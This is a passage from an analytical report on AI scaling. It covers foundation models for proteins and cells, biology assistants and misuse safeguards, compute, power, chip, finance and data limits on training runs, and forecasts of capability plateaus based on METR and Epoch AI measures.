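Some of the extra parameters may still contribute little. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) tested how well each layer of several protein models predicted mutations and found that, as models grew, a subset of the layers contributed most of the useful computation while the rest made small refinements. A smaller model with better data might therefore perform as well. *Are Protein Language Models Compute Optimal?* (Serrano, Ciudad and Molina, 2024) reported that a model with 35 million parameters, trained in a single pass over a reduced dataset,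 predicted sequences about as well as models with 15 billion and 100 billion parameters.

### Predicting how a cell responds

Biologists want to predict what happens to a cell when they switch off a gene or add a drug, without running every experiment. Several groups trained large models on measurements of gene activity in millions of single cells, hoping the models would learn how genes affect one another.

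*Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) tested five such models and two other neural networks. The first test used data from an experiment in which researchers activated 100 genes one at a time and 124 pairs of genes together. The models trained on all the single-gene results and half the pairs, then predicted the results for the other half. The simplest baseline added the separate effects of the two genes. If activating gene A raises the activity of a third gene by 1 unit on a logarithmic scale and activating gene B raises it by 0.5, this baseline predicts that activating both will raise it by 1.5.

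All seven models had substantially larger errors than this sum. Adding effects can't predict interactions, in which two genes together do something unexpected, so a large model should have had an advantage there. The group found 5,035 interactions among 124,000 possibilities. None of the models detected them better than a baseline that assumed the cell would not change.

The second test involved predicting the effects of altering genes that had not been altered in the training data. None of the models consistently did better than predicting the average response to the alterations in that data. The most accurate method was a simple linear model trained on similar experiments in another kind of cell. Data from such experiments helped a good deal more than pretraining on millions of undisturbed cells, which helped very little.

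This benchmark used only four datasets, all from cancer cells, but other groups reached similar results. In a Pfizer study, *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025) also found a simple method that beat the leading neural networks. *Systema* found that averages did about as well as established methods across ten datasets.

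Cole, Huizing and colleagues (2026) reply in *Foundation Models Improve Perturbation Response Prediction* that the answer depends on the model and the data. They work at GenBio AI, which develops some of these models. When they repeated one of the earlier tests, they also saw little benefit from large models. But on a larger dataset, with about 2,000 altered genes in each of four kinds of cell, some models clearly beat the average.

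One study took each model's embedding of a gene and predicted the effect of altering that gene from the known effects of altering genes with similar embeddings. The best embedding, which came from a map of which proteins interact, closed 77% of the gap between the average and the limit set by experimental error in one kind of cell. The ten best embeddings drew on existing biological knowledge, including written descriptions of genes that a language model had turned into numbers. All ten did better than embeddings from models trained on DNA, proteins or cells.

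GenBio's cell model also improved as it grew from 3 million to 100 million parameters, though it still trailed the embeddings based on existing knowledge. Predicting the effects of drugs was harder. In the main test on a large drug dataset, no embedding convincingly beat the simple baselines, though some did when the task was only to predict which genes would change. Although their papers' titles suggest more disagreement, both groups found that information about how genes interact mattered more than a large collection of undisturbed cells.

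### From C2S-Scale to CellGemma

Google and Yale University announced C2S-Scale in October 2025, and Google attributed its success to "following the scaling laws and building larger models", as quoted in The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's new Gemma model helped discover a new cancer treatment pathway*. The model screened more than 4,000 drugs for one that would make tumour cells more visible to the immune system only when a weak immune signal was already present. It picked silmitasertib, which no published study had linked to this effect. In laboratory cells, the drug did nothing alone, but with a low dose of the immune protein interferon it increased the display of the relevant markers by about 50%, according to eWeek's *Google's Gemma Model Helps Uncover Promising Cancer Therapy Pathway*. Google said its smaller models could not identify this conditional effect.

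Fourteen months later, Google released CellGemma, which has a sixth as many effective parameters. Azizi and Barral attribute its accuracy mainly to three design choices. Each of nearly 20,000 human genes has its own token, so the model doesn't split gene names into meaningless pieces. The model also receives information about each treatment, such as a drug's chemical structure or the proteins that interact with a target. Finally, it predicts only how a cell's response differs from the average response. If treatments typically raise a gene's activity by 1 unit and a certain drug raises it by 1.3, the model has to predict only the extra 0.3.

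In Google's 32 tests, CellGemma recovered 49% of the biological signal that a model could have captured. Predicting the average response recovered 33%, and the best earlier model that covers a similar range of treatments recovered 31%. CellGemma was the only model in the study to beat the average-response prediction in all 32 tests.

If other groups can reproduce this result, it is an advance over the models that Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues tested. It doesn't show how much the 564 million cells contributed, though. CellGemma takes its protein interactions from STRING, a database that also supplied the best embeddings in Cole and colleagues' study. The next test should compare CellGemma with a simple method that uses the same database, and with smaller versions of itself.

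Google also tested CellGemma's predictions with the University of Pennsylvania. CAR T therapy uses engineered immune cells that attack cancer cells carrying a particular marker, so it fails when a tumour has too little of that marker. The model ran more than a million simulations, covering nearly 20,000 genes and 15,000 drugs, to find treatments that would increase a marker called GPNMB. Several of the drugs it ranked highly raised GPNMB in thyroid cancer cells. With such a drug, CAR T cells eliminated cancer cells they could not clear alone. The experiment took place in laboratory dishes. The announcement gives no success rate for drugs chosen in other ways, so we can't tell how much work the model saved.

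### General models as biologists

A language model can help with biology by searching the literature, proposing experiments, writing code to analyse the results and calling a specialist model such as AlphaFold to predict a protein structure. It doesn't have to predict amino acids or gene activity itself. This approach benefits from the compute that developers put into general models, and a lab doesn't have to train anything.

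In February 2026, OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had cut the cost of making a protein outside living cells by 40%. The model proposed mixtures of ingredients, Ginkgo's automated laboratory tested them, and the model used the results to propose the next round. They tested more than 36,000 mixtures over six rounds. The work covered only one well-studied protein, and people still had to prepare materials and improve the procedures. The task suited a language model because the laboratory could measure success quickly and cheaply, much as a program can check an answer in mathematics.

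Credit is harder to assign when the result is a discovery. In September 2026, Reuters reported Anthropic's announcement that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. The New York Times then reported that a group in Copenhagen had studied the system for four years and said it had shared its findings with Claude. If so, Claude may have contributed usefully to a discovery already under way, which is a much weaker result than finding the system independently. A dated record of what the researchers gave Claude and what it proposed would help settle the matter, because a successful experiment can confirm an idea without showing where it came from.

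### Misuse

The knowledge that helps people develop medicines could also help someone cause harm. Developers of specialist models have tried to limit this risk by leaving out some training data. Arc excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from Evo 2's training data, and EvolutionaryScale removed data on viruses and toxins for the version of ESM3 that anyone can download. This makes the models worse in those areas, but it protects less once the parameters are public, because other people can train the models further.

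Compute thresholds also work poorly for these models. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of the threshold for general models. Evo 2 and ESM3 exceed it, but AlphaFold 3 used less than half that much compute.

Developers of general models instead set thresholds for dangerous abilities and add safeguards as a model approaches them. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Mythos 5 that without safeguards, the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". But the company judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons.

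Answering questions about biology is different from succeeding in a laboratory. In a randomised trial published in 2026, 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks with either the internet alone or the internet and language models. Of the 77 people with language models, 4 completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without them. The language model group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, and the pooled estimate was a 1.4-fold increase in success, with a plausible range from a 26% reduction to a 2.6-fold increase. The trial is therefore too small to rule out substantial help. It also used models from mid-2025, and nobody has published a comparable trial with the much stronger models of 2026.

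## What could slow the growth of training compute and data?

Money now looks more likely than any physical limit to slow the growth of training compute. Power, chips, data and communication delays all limit the size of training runs, but a 2024 estimate put that limit at 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's run by 2030, and the estimate has held up fairly well. However, the recent growth rate can't last, because training runs have been growing about twice as fast as the supply of new chips. High-quality text may also run short before the end of the decade.

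### The four physical limits

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* examined in August 2024 whether training runs could keep growing fourfold a year. For each limit on that growth, it estimated what one developer could obtain by 2030 and how large a run that would allow. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

| Limit | What one developer might get | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
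| Power at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts (GW) | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power at several linked sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | Equivalent of 20 million to 400 million Nvidia H100s | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Communication delay | – | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Taking the limits together, Epoch AI concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible. It expected power to become the tightest limit, followed by chips.

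The power estimate starts from Llama 3.1-405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100s that needed about 27 megawatts, including cooling. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would take 5,000 times as much compute. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient by 2030, less precise arithmetic to halve the remaining energy use, and runs to last three times as long. The larger run would therefore need only about 200 times as much power, or roughly 6 gigawatts.

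Construction has kept up so far. Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site has about 1.1 GW of power and the computing power of 700,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI. In nine months at 40% of peak speed, it could perform about 7 × 10²⁷ FLOP, a thirtieth of the 2030 figure. Epoch AI found in June that the record for a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, a single site could perform the full 2030 run about three years from now.

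The chip supply is also growing fast enough. The run would need almost 20 million H100 equivalents. Epoch AI assumed that one developer could get about a fifth of the world's supply, so the world would need about 100 million. The world had more than 15 million by January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). If the total grows 2.5-fold a year, it will pass 100 million in early 2028.

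Communication delay limits training because each batch of tokens is used to update the model's parameters, and that update must finish before the next batch starts. The distance between sites matters little. Two trips around an 11,000-kilometre fibre loop linking US data centres would take about 110 milliseconds, which leaves time for 240 million updates in 300 days. At 60 million tokens per batch, that is enough for a run of 6 × 10³¹ FLOP. Delays inside a data centre matter more because chips have to exchange results at every layer of the network.

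Another Epoch AI paper, as summarised by Longterm Wiki, found that training runs above about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP become inefficient on the hardware available at the time, because moving data takes longer than the arithmetic. This delay could make training more expensive well before it makes larger runs impossible. But the 2024 estimate assumed servers of eight chips, and Nvidia now links 72 in a rack, which is one of the changes Epoch AI said would help.

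### Why training has outgrown the chip supply

The compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a likely range of four to six. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown more slowly, by about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to an October 2026 finding in Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Epoch AI estimates that it grew roughly sixfold in 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out.

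Training runs can grow faster than the chip supply if they last longer or use a larger share of the chips:

growth in a run = growth in chip capacity × growth in the run's share × growth in its length

Epoch AI found that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year while the world's stock tripled, so OpenAI's share grew by about a third a year. Epoch AI also estimates that training runs have lengthened about 1.4-fold a year. Multiplying these two factors by 2.5 gives 2.5 × 1.33 × 1.4 ≈ 4.7, close to the observed rate.

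The match may be partly luck. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* found that the computing power used in leading runs was growing 2.4-fold a year, barely faster than the stock of Nvidia chips. Together with longer runs, this explains only about 3.4-fold annual growth in training compute. Less precise arithmetic, which lets the same chips do more operations, may explain some of the remaining growth.

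Runs can't keep getting longer because a developer that starts a run is mostly stuck with the chips and methods it has at that moment. Suppose better chips, better methods and bigger budgets together make a month of training worth r times as much each year. For a model due on a fixed date, a run of T years then achieves an amount proportional to

T × r^(−T)

which is largest when T = 1/ln r. If r is 3.8, the best length is nine months. An 18-month run would achieve about a quarter less, because the developer would have had to start it with much worse equipment and methods. Epoch AI also uses nine months as the practical limit and expects leading runs to reach it around 2027, though it could be any time from 2025 to 2029.

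A developer's share of the world's chips has a limit too. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30% of AI compute in 2025. A company with 10% that increased its share by a third each year would have about 40% after five years, and it would have to outbid Google and Meta for the chips. It could also put more of its own chips into one training run, but it would have to give up experiments or turn away customers, and it could do this only once.

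The largest publicly known training run, for xAI's Grok 4 in mid-2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be 400 times as large. Developers would reach that size in early 2029 if compute keeps growing fivefold a year, or around the start of 2032 if it grows 2.5-fold. If growth stays fivefold until the end of 2027 and then slows to 2.5-fold, they would reach it in early 2030. So Epoch AI's forecast could still come true after runs stop getting longer, as long as chip capacity keeps growing at its present rate.

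Outsiders can't tell whether developers are still on the faster path because the leading companies don't publish how much compute they use. On that path, someone should by now have trained a model with about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

### Delayed sites and unwilling neighbours

In spring 2026, several news outlets reported that half of the US data centre capacity due that year would be late or cancelled. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros (2026) of SemiAnalysis, which checks construction by satellite, rejected this claim in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*. 莊 (2026) gives some of their evidence in *AI數據中心泡沫破裂？*. The pessimistic estimate was that only 5 GW of the planned 12 GW was under construction, but SemiAnalysis could see more than 5 GW at just two cloud companies' own sites. Its forecast of end-2026 capacity at the largest companies' own sites had changed by only about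 1% in six months.

Some delays were real. An Oracle project in New Mexico slipped from 2026 to 2029 because of trouble with a gas pipeline and emissions permits. Many other projects were never likely to be built. Texas's grid operator had received requests to connect more than 410 GW of data centres, about 311 GW of which SemiAnalysis considered speculative.

By November, SemiAnalysis was less optimistic about later years. It pushed back its forecast for 5.8 GW of US capacity that it had expected between mid-2027 and mid-2028, according to EconoTimes' *SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to $923 Billion* (2026). A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need about that much power.

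Local opposition has also grown. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) reports that on 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and favoured limits in 40 of them. Most of these limits fall short of a complete ban. Some last only 180 days, and others apply only to data centres above a certain size, typically 25 MW. But a 25 MW cap would effectively ban training leading models, since Llama 3.1 already needed 27 MW in 2024.

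State governments could have a larger effect. Thirteen states have 70% of the US capacity planned for 2028, according to a SemiAnalysis finding cited in *Data centers reach the ballot in ten governor races* (Linford, 2026). Ten of them elected governors in November. Of the 20 nominees, 11 wanted stricter conditions for data centers and 9 wanted a pause. Texas elected Gina Hinojosa, who has called for an immediate moratorium, according to *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (FOX 2 Detroit, 2026). The outgoing governor had already paused new grid connections during an energy audit, according to the advocacy group More Perfect Union (Slade, Stockton and colleagues, *The midterms’ biggest loser is a political lesson*).

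These votes should have little effect in 2027, because state law often protects projects that already have their approvals. They matter more for 2028 to 2030, when the largest runs in Epoch AI's forecast would need sites that don't yet have approval. Some states may settle for charging data centres more. From January 2027, Virginia electricity customers in a new class for users of 25 MW or more must pay for at least 85% of the delivery capacity they reserve, even if they use less.

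### Chips and memory

The 2024 study predicted that chip production would depend mainly on high-bandwidth memory and on advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and processors into one unit. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* confirmed that these were the bottlenecks in 2025. Memory is still scarce, and the research firm Gartner expects no meaningful relief from high prices until late 2027, according to Network World's *AI is turning the semiconductor market into a $1.6 trillion industry* (2026).

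Production is nevertheless growing quickly. The Taiwanese research firm DIGITIMES expects shipments of AI chips to rise from 15.8 million in 2026 to 26 million in 2027, as reported in 聯合新聞網's *輝達霸權拉警報！2027年AI加速器市占恐剩33% Google急追* (2026). If chips also become 1.6 times as powerful, in line with the trend in leading AI supercomputers, new capacity will grow about 2.6-fold, much as it has since 2024. The average chip may improve less, because much of the growth comes from Google and Amazon, whose chips aren't always as powerful as Nvidia's.

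In the same forecast, DIGITIMES cut its estimate of Nvidia's 2027 shipments by 500,000 because of new US export rules. The rules extend licensing to five more countries and require data centres to report who rents their chips. Demand still exceeds supply, so for now Nvidia can sell the chips it can't export under the rules to other buyers. The rules therefore affect who can train large models more than they affect the total number of chips.

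Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, ranks the limits differently from the 2024 study. In March, he argued in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute* that the US would find enough power and that the main limit by 2030 would be ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print the most advanced chips. He said this before the November votes, but his point about ASML doesn't depend on them. A cloud company that can't get a grid connection can install gas turbines, but no other company makes machines comparable to ASML's most advanced ones.

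### Who will pay?

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a follow-up from September 2025, still considered continued growth feasible. Among the most credible reasons for growth to depart from its trend, in either direction, it listed a change in investors' mood, tight regulation, supply bottlenecks and the automation of AI research. (Developers could also slow down voluntarily, as Anthropic has begun to do.)

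The growth in chip capacity depends heavily on rising budgets. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up 77% from 2025, Tom's Hardware reported after their first-quarter results. The computing power that a dollar buys has risen about 49% a year, according to Epoch AI figures cited in Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape*. Multiplying the two gives 2.6-fold growth, close to the measured rate for new capacity. If budgets stopped rising, capacity would grow only about 1.5-fold a year.

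Companies can no longer pay for all of this spending out of current income. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that capital spending at five large cloud companies was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. Companies have been borrowing more, and Világgazdaság puts AI-related debt issued in 2026 at over $500 billion. The largest cloud companies issued $279 billion of that, more than two and a half times their total for 2025.

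Lenders now distinguish sharply between strong and weak borrowers. In three months, the extra interest they demand for the risk of default rose by 5.57 percentage points for CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, and 1.78 points for Oracle. On $10 billion of new debt, CoreWeave's increase would add $557 million a year in interest.

Suppliers have backed some projects. *Who Pays First* (Perera, 2026) examines filings in which Nvidia guarantees part of the value of nine data centre buildings for OpenAI in Ohio, up to a total of $105 billion. Nvidia had paid nothing under these guarantees by mid-November. The guarantees make it easier to borrow for construction but expose Nvidia to losses if OpenAI can't pay its rent, probably at a time when chip sales are also falling.

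Repaying these debts depends on AI revenue. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter and spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s IPO Puts AI Demand In Focus*. Anthropic also disclosed $900.9 billion in commitments, nearly all for computing, and expects about half of the cost to come before the end of 2030. That averages more than $100 billion a year, up from about $40 billion at the current rate. To keep computing at the same share of revenue, Anthropic would need to average about $180 billion in revenue a year, nearly three times its current rate. OpenAI's finances are weaker. Világgazdaság cites a report that OpenAI could burn $45 billion in cash in 2026, about 80% more than it had forecast.

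On 17 November, EconoTimes reported that SemiAnalysis had cut its forecast of spending on AI chips by 28% for 2028, to $758 billion, and by 40% for 2030, to $923 billion. It did so mainly because leading developers had added revenue more slowly in the third quarter and because debt and equity had become harder to raise. Data centre delays were a smaller factor. Anthropic's published figures don't clearly show such a slowdown. Its quarterly revenue more than tripled between the first and third quarters, although a quarterly total can hide a weaker final month.

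Under the new forecast, spending would still more than double between 2026 and 2030. The cut is also smaller in computing power than in dollars, because SemiAnalysis expects Nvidia to lower its prices. It reduced its forecast of the total area of silicon in AI chips shipped from 2026 to 2030 by only 17%. Daniel Newman, who runs the research firm Futurum, doubts that the outlook had changed so much. He points out that ten days earlier SemiAnalysis had identified more than 9 GW of capacity behind SpaceX's expansion plans. Futurum considers plans for 2027 and most of 2028 largely settled. Goldman Sachs is more pessimistic and thinks AI capital spending could peak as early as the first half of 2027, according to 聯合新聞網's *SemiAnalysis示警 AI基建潮降溫...牽動台鏈*.

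The table shows when a 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP training run would occur at different growth rates, counting from Grok 4. The third row combines spending growth of about 20% a year, roughly what SemiAnalysis now expects, with the 49% annual gain in computing power per dollar.

| Growth in training compute per year | What it assumes | Date of the run |
|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | Runs keep getting longer and taking a larger share of chips | Early 2029 |
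| 2.5-fold | Runs grow only as fast as chip capacity does now | Around the start of 2032 |
| 1.8-fold | Spending grows about 20% a year | Late 2035 |
| 1.5-fold | Spending stops growing | About 2040 |

The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* makes a forecast similar to the lower rows. It argues that compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, so an increase as large as the one in the roughly six years after ChatGPT's release would take 20 to 25 years. The lower rows are probably too pessimistic if chip prices fall as SemiAnalysis expects, but they show that the date depends much more on investors than on engineering.

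### Is there enough text?

Epoch AI estimates that the indexed web contains about 500 trillion tokens, not counting duplicates. The figure could be as low as 100 trillion, for collections that already exist, or as high as 3,000 trillion with private text. At 20 tokens per parameter, 500 trillion tokens are enough for a model with 25 trillion parameters, which would take

6 × (2.5 × 10¹³) × (5 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP

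to train. In 2024, Epoch AI expected developers to reach this point in about five years. The web will grow by only about half by 2030, so new pages won't postpone the date much.

This calculation is optimistic in two ways. Much of the web is spam or other low-quality text. FineWeb, a well-known public dataset, contains only about 15% of the text collected for it, and the same filtering would reduce 500 trillion tokens to 75 trillion. Developers also now train models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, so a given amount of compute uses more text.

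| Tokens per active parameter | Tokens needed for 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP | Passes over 500 trillion tokens | Passes over 75 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 820 trillion | 1.6 | 11 |
| 200 | 2,600 trillion | 5 | 34 |
| 1,300, as for Trinity Large | 6,600 trillion | 13 | 88 |

Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that training on the same text up to four times lowered loss nearly as much as an equal amount of new text would, but that the value of further repetition eventually fell to zero. Four passes over 75 trillion tokens are worth about 300 trillion, enough for a run of 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP at 20 tokens per parameter. If training compute grows fivefold a year, developers would reach that scale by the end of 2027. They can delay the shortage by filtering less strictly, licensing private text or training larger models, which learn more from each token but cost more to run.

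Epoch AI counts about 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video online. At 22 tokens for each image or second of video, they would add about 400 trillion tokens, nearly as many as the web's text. Audio would add another 50 trillion to 100 trillion. This data is valuable for models that have to understand or generate video, but experiments so far suggest that it does little for general performance on text. Transcribing online video would add only about 33 trillion tokens of text, even if someone were speaking during every second of it.

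### When synthetic data helps and when it harms

Developers can also have models write new training data. Epoch AI estimated how much compute this might take if an existing model wrote all the text for a new one trained with ten times as much compute. The new model would have about 3.2 times as many parameters. If it has N parameters, the old model needs about 0.63 × N operations to write a token. Letting the old model reason first takes about ten times as many, or 6.3 × N, and Epoch AI assumes that this raises the quality of the text to the new model's level. Training the new model on that token takes 6 × N. Synthetic data would therefore roughly double the compute needed for the run, which would set a developer back about five months at fivefold annual growth, or nine months at 2.5-fold. Nobody has publicly demonstrated that synthetic data can supply all of a leading model's pretraining.

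Synthetic data can harm models that learn mostly from other models' output. Suppose one in 100,000 of the original documents is of a certain kind. A model that has learned this rate perfectly still has a 37% chance of producing none of that kind when it writes 100,000 documents. A successor trained only on those documents would then never see one. Repeating this over several generations removes more and more rare material, a process known as model collapse. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated it with small language models in 2024. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed the same year that collapse doesn't occur if developers keep the original data and add the synthetic text to it.

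Checking the output helps too, but it works worst on the hardest problems. Suppose a checker accepts 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. If the model is right 60% of the time, 93% of the answers that pass are correct. If it is right only 5% of the time, just a third are. With a checker that accepts only one wrong answer in 1,000, 98% of the answers that pass are correct even at the 5% success rate. Programs can often check that strictly in mathematics and coding, but nobody has an equally reliable way to check a historical argument or a business plan.

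## What do forecasts of a capability plateau rest on?

People who forecast a plateau usually assume that growth in compute will slow and nothing will make up for it, or that today's models lack something that scale can't supply. People who forecast rapid progress assume that a recent trend will continue, or that AI will speed up its own development. By September 2026, growth in Epoch AI's index, the broadest public measure of capability, had not slowed. METR's time horizon, the best-known measure, no longer works well for the strongest models because METR has too few tasks hard enough for them.

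### A plateau in what?

A plateau is a sustained fall in the rate of improvement on a particular measure, so progress can slow on one measure while it speeds up on another. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, OpenAI's base models barely improved at predicting code, so pretraining loss alone would have shown a plateau. Over much of the same period, however, Epoch AI's benchmark index rose about 90% faster than it had before April 2024.

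Companies may need a year or more to reorganise their work around a model, so a developer's revenue could keep growing for some time after its models stopped improving. Revenue could also stall while the models were still improving, if customers had no use for the new abilities.

When benchmark scores level off near 100%, the test has become too easy to measure further progress, so the flat line is not evidence of a capability plateau. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes the usual cycle, in which models learn to ace a test soon after it appears, someone writes a harder one, and nobody can compare the new scores with the old.

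### How METR and Epoch AI measure progress

METR introduced the time horizon in 2025 to put easy and hard tests on one scale. It timed human experts on 170 tasks in programming, cybersecurity and machine learning, which took them from a few seconds to eight hours, according to Infobae's *Inteligencia artificial* (2025). It also recorded how often each model succeeded at tasks of different lengths. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. GPT-2 failed every task that took people more than a minute, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, had a horizon of 59 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, and METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at at least 16 hours.

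METR considers readings above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The tasks are also tidier than most real work, which may involve unclear goals or other people.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar. A higher bar would make the horizon much shorter. Suppose, for illustration, that a model's odds of success equal its horizon divided by the length of the task. A model with a 16-hour horizon then succeeds at 80% of 4-hour tasks, but reaches 99% only on tasks of about 10 minutes. The 10-minute figure would matter much more to a company that wants to use the model without checking its work.

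This is a good reason not to treat the horizon as a measure of what a model can do unsupervised, but it doesn't imply a plateau. In the same example, raising the success rate on a given task from 50% to 99% takes 6.6 doublings of the horizon, or a little over two years if the horizon doubles every four months. Marcus himself notes that METR's curve for 80% success has the same general shape as the one for 50%.

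Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines the results of many benchmarks. It gives each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty, and finds the values that best explain all the scores together. Two models can then be compared even if they never took the same test. The expected score on a benchmark follows roughly this formula, in which s sets how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones:

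score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (ability − difficulty)))

On a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and an s of 0.1, a model with an ability of 150 scores 50%. Each additional 10 points of ability raises the score, first to 73%, then to 88%, 95% and 98%. Ability rises by the same amount each time, but the gains on the benchmark shrink from 23 percentage points to 3, so a plot of this benchmark alone would seem to show progress nearly stopping.

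Epoch AI gives GPT-4 an index score of 125.8, GPT-5 a score of 150, and GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, a score of 167. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and it rose by about 16 a year between GPT-5 and Astra. However, the points have no natural unit, so nobody can say whether the step from 150 to 160 is as large as the one from 130 to 140. The index also needs a steady supply of hard benchmarks, and the easiest to write have answers a program can check.

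### Extending the line

The simplest way to forecast is to assume that the horizon will keep doubling at the same rate. A working month is 167 hours, which is 3.4 doublings from 16 hours. At four months per doubling, roughly the rate that several groups measured in 2026, reaching a working month would take about 14 months, until about mid-2027. If the doubling time doubles to eight months, it would take 27 months, until about mid-2028, so even a severe slowdown would delay this milestone by only about a year.

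The forecast depends heavily on which years of data the forecaster uses. METR originally estimated, based on models from 2019 to 2025, that time horizons doubled every seven months. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* points out that models from 2024 onward gave a doubling time of about three and a half months. The faster rate means roughly tenfold growth a year instead of 3.3-fold, and about 115-fold over two years instead of 11-fold. The post also describes a third possibility, a return to seven-month doublings by the end of 2026.

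The starting point is uncertain too. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* converted Mythos Preview's gain on the Capabilities Index into 2.86 doublings of the time horizon. Starting from Opus 4.6's 12 hours, that gives 87 hours, more than five times METR's lower bound. If that estimate is right, a time horizon of one working month was less than one doubling away in April 2026, and at four months per doubling some model should have reached it by August. We can't determine from METR's tasks whether one did.

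A forecast of this kind doesn't explain why the trend has held, so we can't use it to tell when the trend is about to stop. Marcus compares it to watching a baby double its weight in four months and expecting this to continue until college. He is right that exponential growth always ends, but people could have made the same point in any year since 2019 without knowing when growth would end. Predicting the date requires knowing what drives the trend.

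### Deriving progress from compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, try to supply this. They begin with

Y = F(A × C)

where Y is the time horizon, C is training compute, and A is the quality of a developer's methods, expressed as a multiplier on compute. If A is 3, a training run achieves what would have taken three times the compute with the old methods. F can be any smooth function.

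They then assume that methods improve only through experiments, which also need compute. New ideas get harder to find over time, so steady improvement takes steady growth in experimental compute, E. In the long run,

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of E.

A higher λ means that extra experiments bring more progress, and a higher β means that ideas get harder to find more quickly. If training and experiments each keep a constant share of a developer's research compute, then

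growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of research compute.

γ measures how more training compute affects the horizon when methods stay the same. Whitfill and colleagues estimate it at about 0.45, so ten times the training compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long. They cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β. Together, the two constants give an exponent of about 0.9, so the horizon grows nearly as fast as compute. Halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon.

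These growth rates are logarithmic, so if compute has been growing fivefold a year, half that rate is about 2.2-fold a year, because 2.2 × 2.2 is roughly 5. The table applies the rule to several growth rates, assuming that fivefold growth produced the recent four-month doubling time.

| Growth in research compute per year | Doubling time of the horizon | Time from 16 hours to 167 hours |
|---|---|---|
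| 5-fold | 4 months | 14 months |
| 2.5-fold, as fast as chip capacity grows now | 7 months | 24 months |
| 2.2-fold | 8 months | 27 months |
| 1.8-fold, if spending grows 20% a year | 11 months | 37 months |
| 1.5-fold, if spending stops growing | 16 months | 54 months |

The top row may be optimistic, since part of the recent pace came from a one-time increase in reinforcement learning.

Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's own projections of its spending, under which compute grows at about its historical rate until 2028 and then more slowly. In their forecast, a model that completes half of all month-long tasks arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. For 80% of such tasks, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them has to happen after the slowdown begins.

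Whitfill and colleagues also checked whether the horizon rises with compute in the way the model requires. Within each of the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, developers trained models of several sizes with nearly the same methods. On a logarithmic plot, the horizon rose with training compute in a fairly straight line over about four orders of magnitude, and a single slope explained 91% of the variation within each combination of family and test. The line flattened somewhat at the top. Meta had trained every size of Llama on the same text, so its largest models had relatively little data. Correcting for this raised the explained variation to 95%, but some flattening remained. When they included the remaining flattening in their forecast, the delay before week-long tasks grew from two years to seven.

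The evidence for their constants is thin. It comes from two families of models that were already old in 2026, and METR had measured the Llama horizons less carefully than usual. From the same data, they estimate that better methods have had the same effect each year as a 3.5-fold increase in compute, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2-fold to 37-fold.

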